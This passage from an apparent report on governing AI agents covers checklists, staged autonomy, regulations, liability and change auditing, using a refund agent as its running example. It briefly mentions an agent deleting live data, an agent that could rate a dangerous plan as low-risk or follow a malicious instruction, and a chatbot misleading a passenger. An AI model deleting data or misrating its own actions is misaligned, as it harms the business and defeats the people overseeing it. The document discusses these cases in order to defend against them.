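Checklists tend to grow, and Google at one point required a vice president's approval for every new question on its launch checklist. It later adopted two rules: a previous launch disaster should ideally justify each question, and each instruction must be concrete and practical for developers. Several of the questions above would meet these rules. Replit's agent deleted live data, which justifies question 2, and Anthropic and its partner didn't know about the internet connection, which justifies question 1.

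A checklist based only on past disasters will miss new kinds of failure. Before it launched Android, Google had little experience with software on devices it didn't control. It could fix a bug in Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to browsers, but it couldn't do that with phones. So the launch engineers asked experts in mobile devices which checklist questions still applied and which new ones they needed. A company giving an agent its first payment tool could ask its fraud investigators to review its checklist in the same way.

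Google counts any new code that visibly changes an application for people outside the company as a launch. It has had up to 70 launches a week, so it gave low-risk ones an almost trivial checklist. A feature could qualify if it needed no new server programs and increased traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, 30% of reviews were for low-risk launches. But by 2009, the difficulty of launching a small service was notorious inside the company. Google warns that engineers will sidestep a process they find too burdensome. It later turned the checklist into a self-service tool, according to *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017).

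A shop with several agents would also need a shorter approval route for low-risk changes, but it would have to define low risk differently, because a new model can change how the agent decides every refund without needing a new server program or adding traffic. The shorter route should be open only to changes that leave the model, instructions, tools, permissions and limits unchanged, such as a new colour for the chat window.

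The launch team also helps audit services when reliability engineers first start working with them. Software companies usually call this a production readiness review. It checks whether the people who will run a service can keep it working, while a launch review covers one release. For an agent, the production readiness review would cover questions 7 to 9, because they depend more on the staff than on the model. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, starts with architecture, machines and expected traffic. These matter for an agent too, but an agent can issue wrong refunds even if it stays online all day.

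### The US Army's materiel release

The US Army uses a formal process called materiel release to decide whether equipment may go to soldiers. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing by Mutuel from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, describes three certifications. The safety certification confirms that soldiers can use the equipment safely for its intended purpose in its intended environment. The suitability certification confirms that it meets its performance requirements, and the supportability certification confirms that the Army can maintain and supply it.

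With separate certifications, a good result in one can't hide a bad result in another. The shop's agent might save a lot of staff time, which would count towards suitability, but still send private details to the wrong people. Or it might be safe and useful but depend on a single developer who is about to leave.

Mutuel admits that the current safety requirements are probably not suited to systems with AI, and lists missing guidance and requirements among the problems. The safety office expects release requests for AI systems up to the level at which a person can override their decisions, but not for systems that nobody can override. Mutuel also wants the command that receives an AI system to monitor it and update the risk assessment with what it learns. The process is therefore a good model for what an approver should ask for, but it doesn't yet show how to certify an AI agent.

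### What surgeons learned from a checklist

There is little direct evidence on whether release checklists make AI agents safer. The best-studied checklist in another field is probably the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team goes through part of it aloud before anaesthesia, part before the first incision and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

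*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison after Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

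| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 volunteers | 101, nearly all that perform surgery in the province |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65%, not significant |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82%, not significant |
| Introduction of the list | A local leader, training material and a visit from the researchers | No required team training, though 97 hospitals had some special programme |

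The checklist may still have had a worthwhile effect in Ontario. The 95% interval for the odds of death runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%, and a 20% fall would mean about 150 fewer deaths in 106,000 operations. But the interval excludes a reduction close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals. The Ontario operations were less dangerous on average, since about 61% were on patients who didn't stay in hospital. That can't explain the whole difference, because Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction among inpatients or emergency patients either.

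Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, thinks the likely reason is that the hospitals didn't actually use the list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises his editorial on the study. Ontario's hospitals reported close to 100% compliance, while an observational study in Britain found 55% compliance for the checks before surgery and 9% for those afterwards. Leape also thought three months was too short to see an effect.

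Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use may explain their result, but they also suggest that the earlier study exaggerated the benefit. Staff in the eight hospitals knew researchers were studying the checklist, and people often work more carefully when they think somebody is watching. Haynes and colleagues had found that results didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the room. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the staff knew about the study either way.

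In one Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist. That seems to support Leape, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because teams are probably more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are also more likely to die. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference in deaths.

A later study supports Leape's doubts about self-reported use. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched videos of 45 operations in Copenhagen. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the medical records, but only 47% according to the videos. The study covered only one operating room, and the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some of the other checks silently. But a nurse ticked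 the items on a computer screen, much as a product team might tick the boxes on a release form.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, which introduced the list step by step in a random order. In two Norwegian hospitals, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015). Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. Three meta-analyses also found fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, rates confidence in all three as critically low because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and checked for publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational. The researchers behind the two large studies were still arguing about the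 evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a debate in the medical journal BMJ.

The list probably prevents some complications when teams really use it, but a requirement to report its use doesn't ensure that they do. Even in the eight hospitals, where the list seemed to work well, staff carried out all six tracked safety measures for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%.

Noor should therefore not accept a form on which the product team has only ticked ten boxes. She can ask for the evidence behind each answer and repeat two of the tests herself, without telling the team in advance which two. If she requests a 101-dollar refund and it goes through, the refund limit has failed and she has reason to doubt the other nine answers.

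### Approval boards in software delivery

Many companies require a change advisory board or a senior manager outside the team to approve changes to live software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises evidence against this practice from a research programme on software delivery. DORA's 2019 report found that approval from outside the team was associated with slower delivery, and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a similar finding from the book *Accelerate*, based on survey data from 2014 to 2017.

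DORA suggests that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release many at once, and that a large release is more likely to fail and harder to repair. It recommends that colleagues review each change during development and that automated tests catch most errors.

The FCA analysed over a million changes that financial firms made in 2019 and found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. Review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they considered, and some didn't reject a single change all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, even though major changes usually get more scrutiny.

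The boards may still have helped, because major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without a board. A board that approves nearly everything may make teams prepare better, or it may approve without looking. The approval rate alone doesn't show which, and the same is true of the prompts that Claude Code's users almost always accept. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, which doesn't fit the claim that formal control is useless.

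The survey association is also hard to interpret because, as DORA notes, companies often respond to failures by adding approvals. Companies with strict boards may therefore include many whose software was already unstable, so a board could improve stability and still appear to make no difference. To separate the board's effect from that earlier instability, the researchers would need to compare similar companies before and after a change in their approval process, or assign the process at random.

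The findings probably carry over to small, reversible changes, such as a clearer sentence in the agent's greeting. They are much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Suppose 1.6% of changes cause an incident, and a board prevents one catastrophe in every 10,000 changes. The failure rate would fall from 1.60% to 1.59%, which no survey would detect, even if the catastrophe would have bankrupted the company. Fast delivery also helps most when staff can quickly reverse a bad change, but the shop can't reverse a refund or recall an email.

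DORA recommends that companies detect high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny, and that boards still decide on trade-offs between speed and business risk. The shop could let developers approve one another's routine changes and reserve Noor's time for new tools, wider permissions and higher limits.

### The Nimrod's unfinished safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, supposed to show it was safe to fly. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

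The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. In his 2009 report, excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One hazard, a catastrophic fire around a duct, had both labels. At meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly.

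Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the ministry accepted the safety case with little review or challenge. The wing commander who signed it off had not checked it carefully, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. An independent adviser and the customer's signature added little protection when people relied on the contractor's account of its own work.

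A non-expert could have found the problem. If 40% of the entries in a hazard log are open, a random sample of five will include at least one open entry about 92% of the time. Noor could check five entries in the shop's risk register in ten minutes. She should also read the most serious entries and take the count of open entries from the register rather than from the team's slides. The team can easily lower that count by marking entries as closed, so she needs to read some of the closed ones too.

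Haddon-Cave also criticised what the report calls "paper safety". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists principles for shorter documents, including that they should be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand. An approver is more likely to notice a missing assessment in a 12-page document than in a 1,200-page one.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Noor can make the decision in stages. The shop could start with an agent that only reads, then let it make suggestions, and then let it act within a low cap. Each stage would produce evidence for deciding whether to move to the next.

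Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* gives an example of a coding agent that gains autonomy in phases. At first, the agent can propose changes but can't add them to the main code. It may later add low-risk changes after automated checks, and then install software in a test environment. Even in the last phase, when the agent has earned a good record, it can change the live system only after a person approves.

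For the shop's refunds, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read orders and answer questions from staff | Four weeks without showing staff the wrong order | Any attempt to use a tool it doesn't have |
| Suggestions | Propose refunds, which employees issue | At most 7 wrong proposals in a sample of 500, and a new round of simulated attacks | Four wrong proposals in a weekly sample of 100 |
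| Capped action | Refund one customer in ten, up to 600 dollars a day in total | At most 7 wrong refunds in 500 | Four wrong refunds in a week, or a day that reaches the cap |
| Full limits | Refund any customer, up to 6,000 dollars a day in total | None | The conditions in the acceptance record |

An agent with a true error rate of 1% would meet the limit of 7 errors in 500 about 87% of the time, while an agent with a rate of 3% would meet it only about 2% of the time. The person checking the sample should decide on each refund before seeing the agent's proposal. Otherwise the checker may simply agree with the agent, and the shop would be measuring how much its employees trust the agent instead of how often it makes mistakes.

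At the capped stage, the agent would issue about 70 refunds a week, so the sample of 500 would take just over seven weeks. A two-day attack could cost at most 1,200 dollars, a tenth of the loss under the full limits. The capped stage has an advantage over a single approval because a mistake in the assessment costs less while the shop is still learning.

Google releases most of its software gradually. Engineers install a new version on a few machines and observe it, then extend it to one data centre and finally to all of them. If the new version malfunctions during observation, Google's tools usually restore the old one automatically. Google can also turn many features on for a small share of users, and turn them off again, without a new release.

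Staging works less well for rare failures. At 70 refunds a week, the shop would need more than two and a half years to process 10,000 refunds, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 would probably remain hidden until the agent had its full powers. Attackers may also wait until the agent can pay out money, so months without an attack while it only makes suggestions are no evidence that it can resist one. The shop therefore needs to run simulated attacks before it lets the agent pay anyone.

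The conditions also have to come from somewhere other than the agent. In Microsoft's example, the agent gives its plan a risk rating, and the software runs the plan without approval if the rating is "low". Microsoft rightly wants a rating that software can read instead of a written explanation, but an agent that misjudges a plan or follows a malicious instruction could rate a dangerous plan as low-risk. The shop's refund tool should take the rating from the action inventory, where the agent can't change it.

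Moving an agent back a stage should be easier than moving it up. Everyone involved will want to give a successful agent more power, and few people will want to call a meeting to take it away. The refund tool can automatically return the agent to the previous stage as soon as the agent meets a condition for moving back. To move it up again, the team should have to explain what went wrong, show new results and get Noor's signature.

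## What laws, regulators and official guidance require

The shop wrote its own checklist and decided who signs for which risk. The main AI laws would not have required it to list its agent's six actions or record an acceptance of each remaining risk. In the EU, however, the maker of a hiring system will have to judge that every remaining risk is acceptable, and a US federal agency needs an official's signature before it lets AI decide who gets a benefit. Most official guidance on individual actions is voluntary.

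General law still covers whatever an agent does. If the shop's agent refuses a refund that consumer law guarantees, the shop has broken that law, whether or not anyone listed the action or accepted the risk.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its duties only to high-risk systems. Some high-risk systems are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The rest are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and border control. The shop's agent is in neither group, so the main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. If the agent also judged which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it would be high-risk.

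Article 9 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its own name on it. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable".

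The Act doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who judges it. The provider must describe its risk management in the technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years, so an authority can ask to see the reasoning. A named person also signs a declaration that the whole system complies with the Act, but the declaration doesn't list the remaining hazards. A provider could therefore comply without anything like Adler's signature on the refund entry.

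Article 9 is stricter in other ways. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", with no exception for cost like the one in the US military's standard. The article also doesn't cover the company's own losses. If the shop's agent were high-risk, Article 9 would cover the email that reveals a customer's purchases but not the 280 dollars a week in wrong refunds.

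Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but usually not human approval of each action. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although Green found studies in which the bias persisted after training. The Act requires review of individual results only when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

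Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer (the organisation that uses a high-risk system) must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, and notify the authorities of the result. They don't have to formally accept the remaining risk, even though they know the local circumstances better than the provider.

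None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending regulation came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are part of other products follow on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay should give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not postponed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

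Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee copy the score onto a form. The GDPR also limits which risks an organisation may accept on its own authority. If an impact assessment shows a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

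### Federal inventories, signatures and waivers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most US federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, under its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Each entry describes a use, such as helping doctors review colonoscopy results, rather than the separate actions a system can take. For some widely used commercial AI, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) calls for only consolidated information, so a general assistant that thousands of officials use might get a less detailed entry than a small custom tool.

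Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the rules simply by having an employee approve the output. The agency can still argue that the employee relied mainly on something else.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and, when appropriate, give affected people a human review and an appeal. It must also complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The person accepting the risk receives the reviewer's comments and then signs. Of the AI rules here, this most clearly requires a record that someone accepted the risk, though one signature covers the whole use.

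OMB wants officials to accept these risks at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of the AI use. That should make decisions faster than in the military's system, where more serious risks need a more senior signature. But the official, like the shop's product manager, may also have a target that depends on the system working. This risk acceptance is separate from the security authorisation that federal computer systems already need, so one AI system can require two acceptances.

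An agency that doesn't follow one of the minimum practices needs a waiver. Its chief AI officer has to determine in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision. A waiver works like an accepted risk, since a named official decides on the record to do without a safeguard. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, reassess it if conditions change significantly and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary and the justification.

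Agencies had to have the minimum practices in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using the AI. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The article gives no government-wide total of waivers, but describes the Energy Department as "one of the only agencies with a waiver in use". The waiver exempts a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool, which searches documents for lessons learned, from independent review. The department also classifies the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why it needed a waiver.

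The low number is poor evidence that agencies comply. NASA had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact use, and the State Department's inventory had no information on appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Several large departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had not published updated inventories. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These reclassifications may well have been correct, but they meant the agencies no longer had to follow the required practices or obtain a waiver for those uses.

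Some agencies may prefer to label a use "not high-impact" rather than seek a waiver, because a waiver draws more attention. The National Archives grants waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. An agency must justify a "not high-impact" label in writing only if the use falls into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as screening job applicants. Yet in August 2026, the government's personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The definition of high-impact allows this reading, because a score that only supports an evaluation may not be its "principal basis". But the score may still determine who gets considered if a busy recruiter reads only the highest-scoring applications.

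OMB's description of AI risk covers cases in which a system "silently declines to take an action", a kind of harm that an action inventory can miss. The shop's inventory, for example, has a row for issuing a refund but none for refusing one.

### The six-agency guidance on agents

In non-binding guidance released in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This fits the evidence that models often fail to act on risks they can recognise.

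The agencies say high-impact actions should wait for a person's approval. Their examples are resetting a system, deleting critical records and "network egress", which means sending data out of the organisation's network. Taken literally, network egress includes every email the shop's agent sends to a customer. The shop could reasonably require approval only for emails that list purchases or go to an unusual address, but the agencies don't make that distinction.

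They also want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. They come closest to asking for risk acceptance in an appendix, which advises using only components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of", including any outside processes they may trigger. Taken literally, this would rule out any agent built on a large language model, because nobody fully understands these models. They don't say what a record of risk acceptance should contain.

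The advice that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is the hardest to reconcile with practice. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency among the six, made a similar remark about "mission-critical environments" when announcing the guidance. Cybersecurity Dive reported that businesses are also racing to adopt AI tools.

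The document is also inconsistent on this point, because its introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks while its conclusion tells organisations to begin with such tasks and expand step by step. Many of the recommendations, such as human approval for high-stakes actions, would rarely matter if organisations kept to the introduction's limit. The conclusion is probably more useful, because an organisation already running an agent on sensitive work needs to know how to control it. But the agencies don't define "low-risk", so the shop would have to decide for itself whether a possible loss of 12,000 dollars counts as low-risk.

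### What bank regulators expect

US banks had detailed guidance on models long before they had AI agents. The best-known document, the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 from 2011, covered how banks should develop, validate and govern their models. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

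OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the replacement guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, such as a forecast of loan losses. It is not enforceable, and a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that criticism can still follow when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), as of July the regulators were still planning to ask the public about banks' use of agents.

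In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The title follows an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The OCC uses the new term for the same technology.

The framework resembles an action inventory more than the April guidance does. Its first pillar is the purpose of the system, which OCC (2026) describes as the actions the system or agent may execute. Examiners then consider the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, an assistant that sends email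 could be riskier than one that only drafts it.

The OCC says banks "could" or "may" do almost all of this. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Banks also do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will bear. They should handle AI's contribution to credit, compliance or operational risk through their existing process. A bank that normally requires a senior manager to accept a large operational risk would presumably do the same when an AI agent causes the risk.

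A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because examiners can ask about it. By June, examiners had begun to ask banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions, document requests and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A manager who can't produce a list of the agent's permitted actions will have difficulty answering examiners, even if no rule required the list.

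### NIST and ISO standards

NIST, the US standards institute, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It calls on organisations to document the residual risks that AI systems pose to their buyers and users, but it doesn't specify who should accept those risks. The framework predates the widespread use of agents, and much of NIST's work on agents in 2026 has been preparatory. In January, it asked the public how to secure agents, including how to restrict what they can reach and how to undo unwanted actions. In February, it launched an initiative on agent standards and published a concept paper on agents' identities and permissions.

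NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to single AI agents and groups of agents. This is the work most likely to become binding, because federal agencies already have to use the catalogue for their computer systems. If NIST finishes the adaptation, an official who authorises a system that includes an agent would have a specific list of controls to check.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them, and get designated management to approve the plan and accept the residual risks. The organisation must separately assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society, so a shop could not consider only its own refund losses. It must repeat this impact assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

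ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on carrying out an AI system impact assessment. It covers when to do one, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer examination, how to record foreseeable harms and benefits, and who approves the result. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001 but not 42005, because 42005 only makes recommendations.

The certificate shows that an auditor checked the organisation's management system. It doesn't show that anybody listed what a particular agent can do, and a certified company could still write "accepted by the business" in its risk register if the auditor doesn't sample that entry. It also doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act, for which European bodies are writing separate standards. But certification becomes a duty for a supplier if a customer makes it a condition of their contract.

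The table compares these documents with the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which bind firms and set limits on individual orders.

| Document | Force | Does it reach single actions? | Does it call for a recorded acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Only remote biometric matches | The provider must judge residual risks acceptable, but nobody has to sign for each one |
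| M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | No, it covers uses | Yes, a signature for each high-impact use and a written waiver for each omitted practice |
| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary | Yes | Only in general terms |
| April 2026 bank guidance | Not enforceable | No, and it excludes agents | No |
| OCC examiner framework | Guides examiners | Yes, through permitted actions | Leaves this to the bank's existing process |
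| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | No | Documentation of residual risks, without a named signatory |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | No | Yes, by designated management |
| EU trading rules | Binding | Yes, through limits on orders | A designated person authorises each algorithm |

It is reasonable for binding AI rules to cover whole systems. A legislator can specify the price and size of a trading order, but can't foresee what every agent in every industry will do, and a legal list of actions would soon be out of date. However, rules about whole systems let an organisation give an approved system a new tool without clearly triggering a new decision. Under M-25-21, a change is significant if it "meaningfully alters" the AI's impact, so someone still has to notice when a new tool does that.

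### A written acceptance in court

Adler's signature determines who in the shop is responsible for a loss, but it doesn't bind customers, who never agreed to the risk. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The result would hardly have changed if the airline had accepted the risk of chatbot mistakes in its risk register.

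A record matters more when a court has to decide whether an organisation took reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to omit a precaution if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the shop's agent reveals a customer's private purchases once every 200 weeks, and each leak does 20,000 dollars of harm. The expected harm is 100 dollars a week. If holding certain emails for review would have prevented the leaks and cost 50 dollars a week, the shop was careless not to do it. If the review would have cost 300 dollars a week, leaving it out looks reasonable.

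The same entry in the risk register could therefore support either side, depending on its figures. Courts seldom make this calculation precisely, and people disagree about what a loss of privacy is worth. But an entry that lists estimates and rejected alternatives at least shows that the shop considered the question before anyone was harmed.

The best-known example of such a document being used against a company is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a Ford Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger suffered severe burns. The evidence included an internal report recommending that Ford save $20.9 million by delaying a protective device for its fuel tanks by two years. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award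 and criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

Jurors may punish a company for weighing the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi presented hypothetical accident cases to nearly 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to penalise companies that had made this comparison, and did so more heavily when the company had put a higher value on a life. This is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will pay for more safety. Mock jurors don't hear a full trial, but a company's lawyers have some reason to be nervous about records of such comparisons.

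Keeping no records also carries legal risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of it. The missing records helped the shareholders argue that the directors had not tried to oversee the company's most important risk. In Britain, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, which is hard without a record of the alternatives.

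An organisation can't count on keeping its records secret. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged for it, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. A routine record of accepted risks has an even weaker claim to secrecy, since organisations keep it mainly to run the business. A company can fix a problem afterwards without much fear, because Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence.

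A company can be liable for some harms even if it took reasonable care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer an injury, property damage or the loss of private data need to show that the product was defective, but not that anybody was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The shop's wrong refunds would fall outside these rules, but harm caused by an agent that controls a customer's heating might be covered.

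Insurance may not cover the difference. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT. The report found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The percentage is probably so high because there were very few cases in 2021. Still, the shop should ask its insurer about the agent before it records "insurance" as a control.

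The most damaging record is probably one that promises a safeguard the shop then fails to apply. If Brandt forgets to switch refunds off over a long holiday, his written condition proves that the shop knew of the danger and had a remedy. A vague entry would avoid that problem, but it would leave the shop with no record to show a court why the risk had seemed reasonable. The other side could still use emails and witnesses to prove what the shop knew.

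## Changing and auditing the records after release

Suppose Noor approves the shop's agent in January and nobody edits the inventory until June. Parts of the inventory may be false by then, because the agent depends on a model, tools and accounts that other people can change.

### Changes that make an inventory false

| Change | Example in the shop | What should reopen the assessment | How software can detect it |
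|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The error rate in the refund entry describes the old model | Any change of model, however minor | Log the model version with every call and compare it with the accepted one; rerun a fixed set of test requests each night |
| Added tool | The agent can now issue vouchers, which have no row | A new tool, or a new input on an existing tool | Compare the tool definitions with a saved copy at every start, and refuse to start if they differ |
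| Widened credential | The key for reading orders can now edit them | Any new permission | Export the permissions daily and compare them with the inventory |
| Vendor update | The courier starts charging for address changes | A new version, or a new effect of an old call | Run a test order each night and check the connected systems for unexpected changes |
| Raised limit | A developer changes 100 dollars to 1,000 | Any increase | Attempt a test refund of 101 dollars each night |
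| New reliance on the agent | The purchasing program claims money from suppliers for every lamp the agent calls broken | A new program or team that uses the agent's output | Log which programs read the agent's records, and send an alert when a new one appears |

Some providers offer both a fixed version of a model and a general name that always points to the newest version. The shop should use a fixed version, but providers retire old models, so it will eventually have to switch. If it hasn't tested the replacement by then, it will have to either run an untested agent or go without one.

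The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging every change to an agent's identity and privileges, and auditing regularly for drift. It also warns about systems that check permissions only when they start. If the shop withdraws a permission while such an agent is running, the inventory will show that the action is no longer possible, but the agent may still be able to take that action until it is restarted.

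The software should compare the live system with the version Adler accepted, not with the previous day's version. Ten small changes can each look harmless and still add up to an agent that nobody has assessed.

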